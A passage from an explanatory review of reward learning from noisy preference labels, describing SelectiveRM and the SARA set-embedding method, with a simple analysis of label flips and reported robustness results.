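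Some of the labels that SelectiveRM treats as wrong may come from splitting each comparison and labeling one answer good and the other bad, as seems to have happened with HH-RLHF. Dropping these labels probably helps a model that scores single answers. But the original comparisons may have contained fine distinctions between excellent answers, which a pairwise learner could have used.

### Learning from whole sets of clips

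Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, also break up the pairs, but they don't try to identify wrong labels. Their method, SARA, puts the preferred clips in one set and the rejected clips in another. If the judge called a pair equal, each clip goes into both sets. During training, the program randomly divides each set into two groups, and a neural network summarises each group as a list of numbers. The network learns to make the summaries similar for groups from the same set and different for groups from different sets. Because the groups change every round, the network has to find patterns shared by many clips and can't rely on individual pairs.

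After training, the network summarises the whole preferred set as a vector. The robot's reward at each moment is the cosine similarity between that vector and one summarising its recent behaviour, so the reward is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction.

A simplified case shows why randomly flipped labels do limited harm. Suppose the network just averaged the clips in each set. Flipping a fraction e of the labels would mix the sets and shrink the difference between their averages to 1 − 2e of its original size, without changing its direction. With 20% of labels flipped, 60% of the difference remains, but with 40% flipped only 20% remains, and chance differences between clips can easily hide it.

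The results are consistent with this. Rajaram and colleagues flipped 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of a set of human labels, which probably contained some errors already. SARA's performance was stable up to 20%, while some other methods' scores fell by as much as 73% on particular datasets. At 40% every method got worse, though SARA generally remained competitive. Across 24 combinations of task and noise rate, SARA performed better than each of the other methods by a statistically significant margin, but some methods beat it on individual datasets at low noise.

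Like other methods that split pairs, SARA discards the information in each comparison. This loss should matter most when the clips are close in quality, because the two sets then contain much the same behaviour. An unusual judgement stays in the data, but one clip among hundreds has little effect on the summary. The reward is highest for behaviour that matches the preferred set, which may be a disadvantage if all the recorded clips are mediocre, as they were in T-REX's hopping test.
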